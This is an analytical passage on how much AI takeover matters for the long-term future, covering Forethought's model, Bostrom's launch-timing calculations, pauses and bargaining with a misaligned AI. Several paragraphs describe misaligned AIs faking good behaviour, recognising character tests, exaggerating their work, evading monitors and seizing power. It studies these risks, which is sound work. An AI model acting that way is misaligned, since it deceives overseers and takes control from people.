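The two-factor model has to classify every takeover as either survival or a failure to survive. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts a valueless superintelligence that takes control without killing people as a failure to survive. In Forethought's full version of the model, an outcome doesn't count as survival if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

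If a is 0.1, a takeover crosses this line when r is 0.01. At an r of 0.009, the takeover is worth 0.0009 and counts as a failure to survive, so S is 75% and F is 10%. At an r of 0.011, it is worth 0.0011 and counts as survival, so S rises to 95% and F falls to about 7.9%. The expected value of the future barely changes, but flourishing goes from being 27 times as large a problem as survival to about 220 times as large.

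Alignment work counts as helping people survive if r is below the cutoff of 0.01, and as improving the survivors' future if r is above it. Most estimates of r in this debate, including Greenblatt's 10% to 30%, are well above 0.01, so a strict reading of the cutoff would count the typical takeover as survival. MacAskill and Trammell usually treat takeover as a failure to survive anyway, but giving it a separate value is simpler.

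The same difficulty affects the rule that reducing existential risk should take priority over everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi) argues that the rule makes sense only if nearly every future is either close to the best or close to worthless. That is unlikely if different groups divide up the universe, since each might use its share well or badly. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. A takeover with an r of 0.05 counts as an existential catastrophe by that standard but as survival by MacAskill and Trammell's cutoff.

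### If nobody can predict the far future

Some people think that the effects of nearly all attempts to improve the far future will fade, as those of most past reforms and mistakes have. They make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. This exception doesn't cover AI takeover, because, as Forethought's MacAskill pointed out, opposing a takeover for the sake of the far future means judging one civilisation to be worse than another.

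Someone who thinks nobody can make such judgments has to expect the two civilisations to be equally good, so r is 1 and the long-term gain from alignment, a(1 − r), is zero. They could still work on alignment to save people alive today.

MacAskill replies that some effects might not fade. A government that controlled the world could give an AI a constitution to enforce, store copies of the AI in several places, and check later versions against the original. At the symposium, he said that permanently fixing some feature of the future this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Another participant, who had worried that changes to values and institutions would fade, thought extinction was at least as likely. A successful AI takeover would be a lasting change of this kind, so people who take that possibility seriously already accept much of MacAskill's answer.

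### Making failed alignment less bad

Developers who can't make an AI obedient might still influence its values. Some already write a *model spec*, a document setting out how their AI should behave. Forethought's notes on model specs describe how some of the spec's values could survive if alignment fails. An AI might learn them early, before it could fake good behaviour, and keep them because later training couldn't easily change them. This would favour simple values that come up often in early training. Or the AI might learn most of the spec but make exceptions for behaviour that training rewarded. Such an AI might be generally kind but exaggerate the quality of its work.

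Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, suggests trying to give AIs traits that may be easier to instil than obedience: having no spite, valuing each extra unit of resources less than the last, and caring at least a little whether people get what they want. Researchers could study what kinds of training produce these traits. For example, an AI trained only on zero-sum games might become more spiteful than one also trained on cooperative games.

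Finnveden is more sceptical about giving a misaligned AI a large share of human values, because developers who could do that could probably also make it safe. Developers would also struggle to know whether any trait would last, since nobody can train an AI in the situation that matters, where people have lost control. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and release whichever did best on tests of character, but this would probably fail because the models might recognise the tests. Finnveden considers all these plans significantly worse than alignment.

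Some traits would make a takeover less likely but worse if it happened. An AI that is impatient, avoids risk and has modest ambitions has less reason to seize power. If it seized power anyway, it might use the universe poorly, whereas a more patient and ambitious AI with good values would use it well. In the three-outcome example, suppose developers could raise the value of a takeover from 0.01 to 0.02 by making the AI more ambitious for good ends. This would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of takeover by less than 2.5 percentage points. The notes on model specs lean towards less ambitious AIs.

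They suggest that good habits of moral reflection, such as considering several moral views and taking seriously the possibility of being wrong, involve less of a trade-off. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also likes this approach, because an AI that reasons well could correct its mistaken values, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably protect them. But he thinks it conflicts with making AIs accept correction, and he expects companies to prefer predictable AIs that stick to conventional moral judgments. The conflict is hard to avoid, because an AI that concludes after careful thought that its owners are wrong has a reason to disobey them.

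A spec can also do harm if training an AI to follow it gives the AI skills useful for takeover. If developers train an AI to lie to or obstruct users who are planning a massacre, it may get better at lying and obstruction in general. People monitoring it would then find it harder to tell a real attempt to escape control from the behaviour its developers intended.

The case for this fallback depends on why r is low. If most unaligned AIs would be fairly decent but a few would be spiteful, developers could gain a lot by removing the spite. Suppose 5% of takeovers would be as bad as the aligned future is good. Making those worthless instead would add 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, slightly more than lowering the chance of takeover by a whole percentage point. If Yudkowsky is right that a future with nearly human values can still be worthless, a takeover leaves the most room for improvement, but instilling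 a few good traits would do little for distant galaxies. It might still persuade the AI to leave people the Earth.

### Slowing AI for the sake of the long term

If every future life counts, delaying AI by ten years loses almost no value in itself, because ten years is only a hundred-millionth of the billion or more years available. The larger concern is that something else might destroy humanity during the delay.

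Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching an advanced AI with the risks that build up each year without it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work improves the odds of a good launch faster than the other risks accumulate. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Suppose the risk that a launch leads to takeover is 20% now and would be 18% after another year of safety work. As a share of the value of an aligned future, launching now is worth 1 − 0.2(1 − r), and launching next year is worth 1 − 0.18(1 − r) if we survive until then. The table shows how high the year's risk of extinction from other causes can be before waiting is worse than launching now.

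| r | Highest acceptable risk of extinction during the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% |

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites forecasts of 1% and about 4% for the chance of extinction this century. Even if the whole 4% came from causes other than AI, that would be only about 0.05% a year. If the year's delay really does reduce the risk of unaligned AI by 2 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as r is below about 0.97. The case for slowing down therefore depends much less on r than the choice between alignment and pandemic prevention does.

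Slowing AI could also change how good the aligned future would be. MacAskill suggests that a country with a large lead could stop and start its AI development without losing first place, or that several countries could build advanced AI together. Either plan might leave one organisation with enormous power. In the three-outcome example, suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of takeover from 20% to 15% and raises the chance of the aligned future by the same 5 percentage points. If the concentration of power also lowers the value of the aligned future from 10% to about 9.4% of the best feasible future, the slowdown gains nothing. If it lowers the value further, the slowdown does more harm than good.

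Governments may find it hard to slow AI at all. A country that keeps a promise to slow down could lose to one that breaks it, and laws can't easily stop improvements in software. MacAskill sees some reason for hope because political leaders have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months. Spying would also probably reveal any country that sped up, so its rivals could respond. He thinks limits on new power stations or chip factories may be easier to enforce than limits on research, because other countries can see the buildings.

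### Slowing AI and the people now alive

Delay is much worse for someone who counts only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might save many of them. But if a year's delay cut the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points, and a takeover would kill half of all people, the delay would save about 80 million lives in expectation. These numbers are close enough that the decision depends on exactly how fast safety improves.

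Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence works this out in years of life instead of deaths. In the basic model, the yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40 before superintelligence, and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone, and the risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t = (1/g) × ln[p(m₀ + g)/(m₀ − m₁)]

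where p is the risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the two death rates, and g is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). If the result is negative, the best time is now. Bostrom gives these waits for various risks and rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
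| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety improves steadily but slowly. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, people don't need to wait long.

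The results depend on how people value extra centuries. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone would be 33% instead of 97%. Someone who values each future year 3% less than the year before would never launch an AI if that risk were 50% and nobody could reduce it, although launching it now is the best option in the table.

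Bostrom also expects safety work to go much faster once the finished system exists, since researchers can test the system itself and use its help. In the more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The length of the pause should depend on test results, and testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the system fails a test.

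In the basic model, failure kills everyone, so r is 0 for people now alive. Replacing p, the probability of failure, with p(1 − r) accounts for survivors. If the risk of takeover is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a takeover would kill everyone, the best wait before launch is 8 months. If half of all people would instead survive and live as long as they would in an aligned future, r is 0.5, the 20% risk counts as 10%, and the best choice in the model is to launch now.

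On LessWrong, some readers of Bostrom's paper objected that it leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would make r negative. If a takeover would make people's lives as bad as an aligned future would make them good, r is −1, the 20% risk counts as 40%, and the best wait is about 7 years. So the value of r for the survivors can change the best choice from launching now to waiting most of a decade. One reader thought such fates were most likely if powerful people aligned AI with their own interests. In that case, these fates would make the aligned future worse, and extra time for alignment research wouldn't help much.

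Haggstrom's more basic objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom's analysis ignores both future generations and what people now alive want. Most people would be horrified by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI killed everyone. Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

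In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but it might be one part of a better view and was worth studying separately. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should treat the recommended dates as advice, because someone who gives even modest weight to future generations could reach very different ones. Haggstrom's point about consent applies whichever moral view produced the dates.

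Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If governments exempted military projects, AI development might continue in secret and with more emphasis on weapons. If chips kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A leading company that paused and used its lead to work on safety would avoid many of these problems, but the pause could last only until a competitor caught up. An international ban could last much longer, but it might never end, or might need a dangerously powerful government to enforce it.

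### What is worth doing at any r

Alignment protects people alive now, whatever r is for the far future. If a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people, as Greenblatt guesses, reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point saves 40 million lives in expectation. Reducing the chance of extinction by the same amount saves 80 million. Someone who thinks r is above 1 would have to weigh these deaths against the better civilisation they expect from the AI, and most people would think it wrong to let billions die for that.

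Preventing disasters that kill many people but not everyone is also worthwhile at any r. Such disasters are more likely than extinction, and MacAskill thinks they could do lasting damage to the future. They might destroy today's democracies, and he doubts democracy would be as widespread if history ran again. They might also leave the survivors less trusting and willing to cooperate. Such a badly run world might also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

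People may also be able to make deals with a misaligned AI before it is sure of winning. Suppose it has a 60% chance of taking everything in a fight, and people have a 40% chance of keeping everything. If value is proportional to resources, people should accept any certain share above 40%. This threshold is the same for any r below 1, because keeping a share x is worth x + (1 − x)r and fighting is worth 0.4 + 0.6r, which are equal when x is 0.4. An AI that dislikes risk might prefer a certain 55% to a 60% chance of everything. A deal that gave people 45% would then suit both sides and avoid a deadly war. People would need a way to ensure the AI kept its promise after it became stronger, and the AI would need some assurance about people too.
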